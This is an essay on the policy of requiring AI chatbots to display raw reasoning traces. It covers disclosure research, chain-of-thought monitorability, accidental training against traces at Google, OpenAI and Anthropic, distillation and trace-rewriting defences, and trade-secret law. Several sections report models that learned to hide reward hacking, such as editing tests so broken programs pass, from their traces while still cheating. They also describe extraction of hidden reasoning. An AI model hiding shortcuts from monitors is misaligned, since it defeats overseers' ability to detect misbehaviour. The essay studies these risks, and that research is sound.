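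Menu calorie counts have had much smaller effects on customers. A 2025 Cochrane review found an average reduction of 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Restaurants responded somewhat more. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a comparison of nine fast-food chains, five with outlets in places that required calorie counts and four without. The first group added more healthy main dishes, but the average calories per main dish changed similarly in both groups.

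Energy labels also seem to have influenced manufacturers more than shoppers. So many appliances in the European Union reached the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect companies overestimate how closely customers study these labels, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. They doubt the effect will last once companies notice how few customers look at the labels.

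This is probably the most promising way for a display requirement to work. The electronics shop might drop its hidden instruction for fear that one customer would find it in a trace and post it online, and every other customer would then get better advice without opening the panel. But companies may improve what they disclose without improving the product. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of published hospital ratings in which hospitals became reluctant to treat the sickest patients, who were likely to lower their scores. The ratings led to higher costs and worse results, especially for those patients.

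### Conditions for success, applied to traces and summaries

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. Customers must see the information while choosing and change their choice because of it, and sellers must notice and respond. A grade in a restaurant window suits this process well because diners see it just before they decide whether to go in.

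The review by Loewenstein and colleagues contains evidence on what makes each step more likely. Shorter, simpler disclosures sometimes help. In a trial of letters to Americans who had not claimed a tax credit, 14% claimed it after receiving the basic notice. A simpler letter raised this share by six percentage points, and a more complicated one lowered it by four. But giving investors a short fund prospectus instead of a long one did not measurably change their choices.

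People also need to be able to compare options easily. Until 1995, the magazine *US News* listed its top 25 American universities in rank order and the next 25 alphabetically, with each one's rank printed beside its name. A change in rank within the second group had no effect until the magazine listed those universities in rank order too. In a trial with older Americans, 28% of those who received a letter comparing what drug insurance plans would cost them switched plans, compared with 17% of the others.

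Even a short delay or distraction between a disclosure and the decision can greatly weaken its effect. Somebody must also be able to check the information. A laboratory can test a car's fuel consumption, but nobody can establish whether a doctor sincerely believes that a clinical trial would suit a patient. Loewenstein and colleagues consider mandatory disclosure useless for claims like the doctor's, although a law can still require the doctor to reveal any referral fee. Complicated information is more useful when somebody can interpret it for other people. American rules on hazardous chemicals at work seem to have had more effect where a union could explain the information to workers.

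| Condition | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Only when the model wrote little | Usually |
| Comparable | No, since models differ in how they write and how much | Only if a rule fixes the format |
| Timely | Available with the answer, but a long one delays the decision | Yes |
| Verifiable | An examiner can confirm that the model wrote it, but not that it explains the answer | An examiner with the trace can check that the two match |
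| Usable by intermediaries | Yes, if they can obtain it in a form software can read | Poorly, since they can't recover what it leaves out |

Summaries meet more of the conditions that matter to ordinary users, and raw traces are better for specialists. Neither helps users much in comparing products. A restaurant grade helps diners choose between restaurants, but users see a trace only after they have chosen a chatbot and asked a question. The trace can help them decide whether to accept that one answer, but it gives little indication of whether a competitor's chatbot would be more reliable.

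Standard headings could make summaries somewhat easier to compare. A rule might require every summary to list the assumptions behind the answer, the sources the model opened and any instruction from the seller about what to recommend. An examiner can also check the last two items against the product's records instead of the trace. To choose between products, though, users would need figures based on many answers, such as how often each chatbot's recommendations follow a seller's undisclosed preference.

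### Whether a few readers can protect the rest

Supporters of disclosure often reply that most people don't need to read it. Economists call this the informed minority argument. If enough customers read the contract and refuse bad terms, a seller that can't tell readers from non-readers will offer everybody good terms to keep the readers' business. American courts and scholars have used this argument to defend contracts that hardly anybody reads.

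Bakos and colleagues tested whether enough software shoppers read licences to make companies offer fair terms. In one theoretical example, a third of customers have to be informed, but only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence. The researchers also estimated that a company would save money by leaving out one customer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support, even if everyone who read the licence then refused to buy. This would probably be true even with a hundred times as many readers. Companies might still offer fair terms to protect their reputation, but the study did not test this.

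The argument is even weaker for reasoning traces, which differ from one conversation to the next. Every buyer of a software product gets the same licence, so one careful reader can find a bad clause that affects them all. Someone who reads a trace about train tickets learns nothing about the mistake in a stranger's medical answer, and so can't prompt the company to fix it. A few readers can protect other users only from problems that recur across many conversations, such as the electronics shop's instruction.

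The number of people who read traces matters more for finding recurring problems than the share of users who do. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and users open 0.2% of the traces. Too few people would be reading to put commercial pressure on the company, but they would still open 20,000 traces a day. If a few readers recognised a hidden sales instruction and sent it to a journalist, the publicity could change the company's behaviour. Reports on toxic emissions have worked similarly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which American companies with poor public ratings for their emissions later improved more than companies with better ratings or none.

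A second AI model could also read an 11,000-word trace for the user, far faster than a person could, and list the assumptions the user should check. Many products already provide a similar summary, but in this case the user or a consumer organisation would choose the model that writes it. That model would need the raw trace, and it could find only what the trace contained.

An earlier attempt to automate the reading of privacy policies, a standard called P3P, had little success. It let websites publish their policies in a form that software could read, so a program could tell users whether a policy was acceptable to them. Popular browsers supported P3P, but according to McDonald and Cranor, most users remained unfamiliar with it. An AI trace reader would probably need to be on by default to reach the people who never open the panel.

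A law could make use of expert readers and their software by letting users export raw traces to researchers, journalists or consumer organisations, or by granting audit access, without displaying 11,000 words to users.

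## Whether mandatory display would make developers clean up the trace

A display requirement would let customers, journalists and courts read raw traces, which would give companies a reason to change what the traces contain. Developers might then build models whose traces reveal less than they do now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, makes this objection in an issue brief that shares its title with the paper by Korbak and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The forum declines to recommend public disclosure of raw traces because developers might feel pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them. Its members would have to obey a display requirement, so each step of the argument is worth examining.

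Developers would lose information too, because they read traces to catch models that misbehave. OpenAI monitors complete records of what Astra does inside the company, including its traces, and runs a parallel system on all outside use of Astra that involves tools. If OpenAI trained the model to write cleaner traces for customers, its monitors would have less information, because they read the same text.

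### From an embarrassing sentence to a different trace

Suppose the electronics shop has to display its assistant's raw traces. One trace contains the line "shop wants own brand first, lead with those", which did the shop no harm while it was hidden. Now a customer finds the line and posts it online, and a newspaper prints it. Some customers leave, and one quotes the line in a lawsuit.

The shop can drop the instruction, as supporters of the law want. But the model's developer also loses business if the model's traces embarrass the shops that use it, and the developer can respond in other ways.

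| Developer's response | Text the customer sees | Text the developer's monitors see |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to write more acceptable traces | Cleaner | The same cleaner text |
| Edit the trace before display | Cleaner | The original |
| Build models that do less of their reasoning in writing | Shorter | The same shorter text |

Editing the trace before display does the least damage to safety because the original text survives, but a strict raw-trace rule would forbid it. A developer that must show every word and wants fewer awkward ones has to change the model.

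Developers may want to clean up traces for safety as well as to avoid embarrassment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) list showing traces to users among the incentives to train the traces. In their example, a user asks for help making a dangerous chemical, and the model may write down details about the material before it decides to refuse. A company that displays the trace has to keep those details from the user, and it might do so by training the trace to follow its usage policies. The model could then also learn to leave its harmful intentions out of the trace.

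A developer would rarely redesign a model just to avoid bad publicity, since the design also determines how fast, cheap and capable the model is. But a law that covered only written reasoning would give developers another reason to choose models that reason less in writing.

### Why a penalty on words can miss the behaviour

The effect of cleaning up a trace depends on what earns a high score in reinforcement learning. Take a model that learns to write programs. It can solve a problem properly or take a shortcut, such as changing the tests so that a broken program passes. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. A developer who dislikes reading about shortcuts in the trace might score each attempt like this:

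score = points for the result − P × M

M is 1 if the trace mentions a shortcut and 0 otherwise. P is the size of the penalty. In the invented figures below, proper work earns 6 points on average because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 10.

| What the model does | No penalty | P = 5 | P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works properly | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 5 | −40 |
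| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a penalty of 5, proper work scores higher than an openly discussed shortcut, as the developer intended. But an unmentioned shortcut still scores highest, and raising the penalty tenfold doesn't change its score because M is still 0.

Training doesn't always produce the highest-scoring behaviour, because a model can learn only from what it happens to try. It may learn to do the task properly before it ever takes a shortcut without writing about it. Some shortcuts are so complicated that the model has to plan them in writing. In laboratory tests, Baker and colleagues found that penalising signs of cheating in the trace reduced cheating at first, but with enough training the model still cheated fairly often and its trace no longer showed it.

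To discourage the shortcut itself, the developer has to detect it without relying on the trace, for instance by inspecting the finished program. If inspections catch a share c of all shortcuts and each one caught loses P points, an unmentioned shortcut earns 10 − P × c on average. Proper work then scores better whenever P × c is greater than 4. Inspections would have to catch more than 80% of shortcuts with a penalty of 5, but just over 8% with a penalty of 50. A large penalty is therefore very effective against unmentioned shortcuts, but only if it applies to behaviour that somebody can detect independently and not just to the words in the trace.

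Public criticism of displayed traces would often resemble the penalty on words, because customers who complain about the line on own-brand products can easily see whether the line disappears but not whether the assistant has stopped favouring those products.

### Google's accidental penalty

In a small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. It did not use the run for any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the mistake as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

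During training, the model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, but the features of solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

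These numbers measure different things, so they can't sensibly be combined. The 61% describes how often certain words appeared, and the 26% describes certain features of solutions. Only the last two figures measure shortcuts, as shares of all those the model took. If it had taken 1,000 shortcuts at each stage, 112 would have been missing from the traces at the start and 364 at the end.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the trace hidden, in which the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the decline.

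The result is close to what the formula predicts and comes from a major developer's own training, but it is only one small run. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its traces remained quite useful, and the run can't show whether more training would have eliminated those mentions too. It also didn't involve customers. It shows what a penalty on the trace can do, but not how likely a display requirement is to make a company apply one.

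### Traces that OpenAI and Anthropic graded by mistake

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a larger scale, with less obvious effects. During some of the training of its recent models, the graders, which are language models that score each attempt, could read the traces. They were not instructed to penalize anything in the traces, but what they read could still have affected their scores. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. The company concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence.

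OpenAI found no easily measurable difference in the graders' scores when the graders could see the trace. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the measure was unaffected. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI also deliberately put pressure on traces in experiments, all but one of which affected more attempts than the accident had in any released model. The pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the traces sounded.

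Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. Part of the remaining concern is about scale. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. The review guesses that the full training might have involved ten trillion tokens, which gives a rough upper limit on the text affected:

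10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

That is a tiny fraction of the training, but it may still be more than almost all research on how quickly training damages traces has used. OpenAI knows the true scale and treats it as commercially sensitive.

The other concern is that a general measure of monitorability could miss the loss of one rare kind of sentence. If a model mentioned a desire for power in one trace out of 1,000, and the grader gave those attempts lower scores, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its traces stayed the same. Monitors would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, but its developers would have lost a warning about its goals. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

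This gap in the evidence matters more for a display requirement than it did for the accident. When a grader happens to see a trace, its scores may depend on any part of the trace or on none of it. If traces were displayed, journalists would pick out the rare alarming sentence, and a company that wanted to avoid more bad coverage would train against sentences like it. OpenAI's experiments are therefore reassuring about weak, unfocused pressure, but much less so about the targeted pressure that publicity would create.

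A technical error at Anthropic exposed reasoning traces to graders in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent it.

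Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the 8% error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If the examples are independent, the chance that none of the 100 would show the error is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. Redwood considers the exposure a significant reason to trust Mythos Preview's traces less, but it did not measure how the traces had changed.

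The same article praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders from seeing traces. OpenAI later found that it had not fully done so. Even specialists who follow these companies closely could not detect the lapse from outside.

No display requirement caused these accidents, and most of the models involved had hidden traces, so hiding a trace does not guarantee that training won't affect it. But all three companies now treat such exposure as something to avoid. If the law made awkward traces bad for business, a company might deliberately do throughout training what OpenAI did by accident in 1.5% of attempts.

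### What voluntary display shows

No country has required companies to display reasoning traces, so nobody has observed how developers would respond. Supporters can reply that a requirement wouldn't force developers to train on traces, and can point to companies that displayed them raw. Their better example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trace Anthropic displayed without first training it to sound like Claude's answers.

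DeepSeek's R1 is a weaker example, because DeepSeek did train the trace with readers in mind. According to its 2025 technical report, an earlier version wrote traces that mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek wanted to share readable reasoning, so it trained R1 on tidier examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek also checked the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content.

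Tidier language doesn't necessarily make a trace less honest. In Anthropic's hint tests, R1's traces were more faithful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall, but less faithful on the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorized access. This is what one would expect if R1 had learned to keep objectionable material out of its traces, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

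Both companies also chose to display their traces, and Anthropic was free to stop, as it soon did. A company legally required to display the trace can't go back to hiding it, so it must either accept the consequences of awkward text or change the text. Voluntary display therefore probably understates the pressure a mandate would put on developers to clean up the trace. The published hospital ratings that led some hospitals to avoid very sick patients are a closer comparison, since those hospitals couldn't withdraw from the ratings either.

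Developers also have reasons not to clean up their traces. Doing so weakens a company's own monitoring, and OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Few users open reasoning panels, so most strange sentences in the traces would go unnoticed. The companies most likely to train against traces are probably those that do little monitoring, since they would lose little by it.

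Traces may also become less revealing without any law, as Astra's greater control over its trace suggests. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI treats such control as an imperfect indicator of monitorability, since a model that can shape its trace may not do so. Greater control does suggest, however, that developers would need less training to get the traces they wanted. A fair assessment of a display requirement would count only the information lost because of the requirement, beyond the loss already under way.

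### What a separate summary protects

Showing users a summary of the reasoning can remove much of the incentive to change the trace itself. The reasoning model writes freely, and a second model turns the trace into a presentable summary. If readers complain, the company can retrain the second model without changing the first. Baker and colleagues recommend summaries for this reason, and OpenAI hid o1's trace in 2024 partly because it also wanted to leave the trace unaltered.

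The protection fails if a company trains the reasoning model on readers' reactions. Companies often ask users which of two responses they prefer and train on the choices. Suppose two answers about headphones are equally good, but one comes with a summary that mentions the shop's instruction, and users prefer the other. If the company rewards the reasoning model for the preferred response, the model becomes slightly less likely to write whatever led to that summary. Baker and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker than that of direct training against a monitor, but they did not measure it. A company could avoid most of the effect by collecting preferences from people who see only the answers.

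A company can also sanitise the summary. If the trace contains "shop wants own brand first", the customer might instead read "Looked for well-reviewed headphones under €100", which suggests an impartial search. An examiner with the raw trace could still find the omission, unless the company had also trained the model to leave the instruction out of the trace.

Letting developers show a summary instead of the full trace would only partly remove their incentive to clean it up, because an accurate summary of an embarrassing trace is also embarrassing. The more strictly the law requires a summary to report what matters, the more a developer gains from a trace with nothing awkward to report. The incentive disappears only for material the summary may leave out, such as false starts, a rude tone or details about a dangerous chemical.

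The law could require the summary to take the seller's instructions from the system prompt and the model's web searches from the product's logs, so no one would gain by keeping them out of the trace. The summary would then need the trace only for things recorded nowhere else, chiefly the model's assumptions. Few companies would be much embarrassed if users saw, for example, that a model had assumed a ticket covers three people.

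Audit access carries a similar risk. An examiner who finds an alarming sentence might impose a fine that costs the developer far more than bad publicity would. A regulator could reduce the incentive to clean up the trace by penalising what the product did and treating the sentence only as a reason to investigate.

### Pressure on answers that spills over into traces

A company can change a trace without ever grading it. The model uses the same parameters to write the trace and the answer, so training one can affect the other. Customers already complain about answers, and companies already train answers to be polite, careful and in line with their policies. Baker and colleagues thought that this pressure might also affect the trace. Redwood Research reports that researchers have since observed this effect, and considers it plausible that it matters more than OpenAI's small accident did.

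Greenblatt suspects that it has already affected Claude. In an appendix to Redwood Research's article on Anthropic, he guesses that Claude models put considerably less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's models do. He doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects instead that Claude does not strongly distinguish the trace from the answer and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where ordinary training acts on it. He gives no measurements.

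Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so changes in an older model's traces may also carry over to a new model. Fixing the grading system would not remove those changes from the new model.

In another experiment, models produced misleading traces even though no penalty specifically targeted the traces. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models on tasks that allowed shortcuts. Some of the training included a KL penalty, a common way to lower a model's score when its writing drifts too far from the original model's. With this penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while their traces described genuine attempts to solve the problem. This may be because descriptions of honest work were closer to the original model's writing and so drew a smaller penalty.

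Spillover weakens the objection to display in one respect, because training on answers already affects the trace that a display law might damage. It also means that showing a summary written by a second model protects the trace only partly. Complaints about the trace no longer reach the reasoning model, but complaints about its answers still do.

### Forbidding training on traces

A legislature could require developers to display the trace and forbid them to train on it. This would set P to zero in the earlier formula, so training would not reward the model for leaving a shortcut out of the trace. Companies might even welcome such a rule, since it would stop competitors from presenting cleaner traces.

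The accidents suggest that companies would sometimes break the rule without knowing it, and enforcing it against a company that broke it on purpose would be a separate problem. The rule would not cover spillover. Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing training on traces, because that alone might not keep the traces monitorable.

A complete ban would also block training that makes traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace for its mutual information with the output, which is the amount that reading the trace reduces one's uncertainty about what the model will produce:

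mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the trace

If a model takes shortcuts in half of its attempts, someone who hasn't seen the trace can only guess which ones. The reward depends on how much of that uncertainty the trace removes. A trace that always distinguishes those attempts gets the full reward, while one that describes honest work every time gets none. Unlike the penalty on mentions, this reward is lower when the model leaves its shortcuts out of the trace.

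The method needs no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular reader. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces. The measure is limited because a trace that only stated the answer in advance would predict it very well without explaining it.

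Some developers also want to keep the option of training traces. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, mentions a framework for deciding when developers can safely do so. The Frontier Model Forum's brief advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", but only if all else is equal. That condition allows for process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps as well as for a good result. Process supervision may make models safer even if it makes their traces harder to monitor.

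A narrower ban could prohibit training that makes traces more acceptable to readers and permit training that makes them more informative. Both kinds of training score the trace, so an inspector could not tell them apart by checking whether the scoring system had access to it. The law would have to require inspectors to check what the score rewarded and whether the model mentioned its shortcuts more or less often after training. The second check needs an independent count of shortcuts, because in Google's run the penalty looked successful when judged by vocabulary alone.

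## Copying, trade secrets and sensitive content in raw traces

Even a developer that never altered its traces would have reasons not to display them. Competitors could train their own models on the text, and some of it may qualify as a trade secret. A trace may also contain material that the answer leaves out, such as personal data, dangerous details or a business customer's confidential instructions.

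### What a rival can learn from a trace

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate text written by a teacher model. A company may distil its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for cases where an outsider collects the outputs of a company's model, often in breach of the company's terms of use, and trains a competing model on them. The forum calls reasoning traces a prime target and warns that the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

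The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's response one token at a time. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the usual formula for scoring its predictions, which for a single response is:

penalty = −[log P(first token) + log P(second token) + … + log P(last token)]

P is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and all the earlier tokens. A token the student gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one it gave 1% adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total penalty.

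In the ticket example, the student has 15 words to predict from the answer and about 70 from the raw trace, but the content matters more than the length. The student can learn only that the group ticket was the right choice at these prices if it sees just the answer, while the trace can teach it to multiply people by days by price, check whether the ticket covers everyone, and redo the sum for a late arrival. It can use those steps on other problems, and they are easier to imitate because a small model that can't work out the answer in one pass may manage each written step.

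### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much full reasoning traces add to the summaries that users see. A teacher model of the same class as Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's summaries and another on its full traces. Both copies then had a small amount of reinforcement learning and took two cybersecurity tests. The table gives their scores in per cent, as reported in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

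| Test and reasoning allowance | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6 | 38.4 |
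| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The student models were trained only on examples of permitted, defensive work, but the one trained on full traces became better at attacking. OpenAI concludes that training on traces gives a model skills that carry over to other tasks, and that hiding them limits how much ability a copier gains.

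The results also support a weaker conclusion. After reinforcement learning, the student that learned from summaries reached 73% of the full-trace student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It also did better than the full-trace student had before reinforcement learning, and with a small reasoning allowance, it scored higher than the full-trace student. The scores don't show how much either student gained from OpenAI's text, because that depends on what the student could already do. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, has a commercial interest in the result, and plans further tests.

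Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues are more sceptical about secrecy in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that testing a defence straight after distillation gives a false sense of security, because a real copier would then use reinforcement learning. In their experiments, data easily obtained from current developer interfaces improved student models' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They expect any defence to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the traces approximately.

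OpenAI's full-trace student kept its lead on both tests, perhaps because the reinforcement learning was light or because hacking depends more on the details of the reasoning steps. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about reasoning in general, showing raw traces would harm companies less than they claim, because summaries already reveal most of what is valuable. But companies could use the same finding to justify showing no reasoning.

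### How much secrecy protects

Hiding traces has not prevented copying, according to the American government. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly in this way, when OpenAI was already hiding o1's traces.

Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an operation to extract hidden reasoning, which it first observed in early July. OpenAI linked the core of the operation to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

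A copier can also get traces without stealing them. Many models, including R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, have open traces, and DeepSeek expressly allows people to train on R1's output. Hidden traces should therefore be compared with the best open ones, but OpenAI compared its traces with its own summaries. If, for example, a student model trained on a good open model's traces scored 33% on ExploitBench, OpenAI's traces would add 3 percentage points rather than almost 10.

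Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects its lead over open models. Rivals evidently value that lead, given how much trouble they take to get hidden traces. But secrecy is useful only while the lead lasts, so a legislature would have less reason to protect the traces of a two-year-old model that open models have overtaken.

Hidden traces have also become harder to copy. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 may therefore understate what a company would now lose if it had to display its traces.

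A raw-trace rule would make these defences pointless, since anyone with an account could read the traces. The company could still limit how many questions each account can ask and close accounts that seem to work together. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI already closes thousands to tens of thousands of them a week. But more than 4,000 accounts took part in the July operation on its two busiest days. At 100 questions each, 4,000 accounts could collect 400,000 traces in a day.

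The defences also inconvenience honest customers. If a developer's software edits an earlier part of a conversation, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that followed and has to redo it, which takes time and money. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an AI agent is doing. He accepts that traces are not always reliable, but thinks they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. This is a good argument for giving businesses that run agents access to traces, but it is less relevant to a consumer asking about train tickets.

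### Traces altered to spoil copying

A company that had to display traces could change the displayed text so that it taught a student badly. Ma and colleagues use a second model to rewrite each trace. They want a rewrite to meet two conditions:

student's accuracy with original traces − student's accuracy with rewritten traces > δ

teacher's accuracy before rewriting − teacher's accuracy after rewriting ≤ ε

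Here δ is large and ε is small, so the copy should get much worse while the original product stays about as good. The rewritten trace must also keep its meaning and read naturally, so that a copier can't easily detect the change. The best version of the method cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for stronger students. The rewriting model can also add a watermark, an arbitrary association that a student learns and that later identifies it as a copy.

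TraceGuard, the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026), deletes sentences from the trace instead. It targets sentences with an unusually large influence on the answer, mostly ones in which the model makes a plan or expresses a doubt, and finds likely candidates by looking for openings such as "Wait", "Alright" and "Hmm". When it removed up to 50 such sentences from each trace, about 35% of the text, a small Llama student's score fell from 20.89% to 15.75% on a mathematics test and from 49.20% to 38.20% on a general knowledge test. The teacher's answers did not change, because TraceGuard edits the trace after the teacher has finished.

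*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that led to it. When a larger student model was trained on the reformulated traces instead of the originals, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 54.17% to 46.8%.

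These numbers could understate the damage to consumers. TraceGuard would delete "Wait, does the group ticket cover three people?" from the travel example and leave "User didn't say. Probably, assume yes." The traveller could tell that the answer depended on an assumption, but not which one. In advice, the doubt is often the most useful part. Hartman and colleagues consider such sentences safe to delete because they add nothing to the substance of the solution, which may be true when the task is a sum.

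The traveller probably wouldn't notice, either. Hartman and colleagues criticise two earlier methods for leaving text that users can't follow, such as a passage containing "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Readers can at least tell that something is wrong with such a passage. A well-altered trace reads smoothly, and participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study thought that smoother texts had fewer gaps.

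Professional copiers may handle altered traces better than consumers can. The three American agencies report that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect defensive changes, and Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences fail once the student model is trained with reinforcement learning. The alterations could therefore mislead the consumers the law is meant to help while only delaying the copiers.

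These are laboratory methods, and the three papers don't show that any company applies them to a consumer product. A display requirement would give companies a reason to use them. A law that defined a raw trace as the exact text the model generated would forbid all three methods, but one that accepted a "substantially complete" trace might allow them. Only someone with the original trace could tell whether the displayed one had been altered.

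### Trade secrets and forced disclosure

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. California's definition, as PPC Land notes, also depends on the information being valuable because it is unknown. Publication ends the protection, so a company that shows its secret to people with no duty of confidence can't then stop others from using it.

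A law that forces publication may therefore destroy property. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to get its pesticides approved. The Court considered the kind of action the government had taken, how much it cost the company, and whether it upset the reasonable expectations behind the company's investment.

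The answer depended mostly on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978, the law specified in advance how the EPA might use and disclose the data companies submitted. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so it had no taking claim for data submitted under them.

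Massachusetts lost a similar dispute over a 1996 law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as a taking, although the judges in the majority gave differing reasons. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have made them worthless as secrets. According to the lead opinion, permission to go on selling a legal product was not a fair exchange, and publishing complete recipes was unlikely to do much for public health.

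Under *Monsanto*, a display requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only models released after its adoption, since companies would know the terms before they invested. Later decisions make this less certain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court read *Monsanto* narrowly and said that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. An AI company could argue the same about selling a chatbot. It could also cite *Philip Morris* to argue that the public gains too little, because experiments have not yet established that traces help people judge answers.

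A current lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, may show how courts apply these rules to AI. xAI sued over California's training-data law, AB 2013, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the complaint alleges that the law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation. xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

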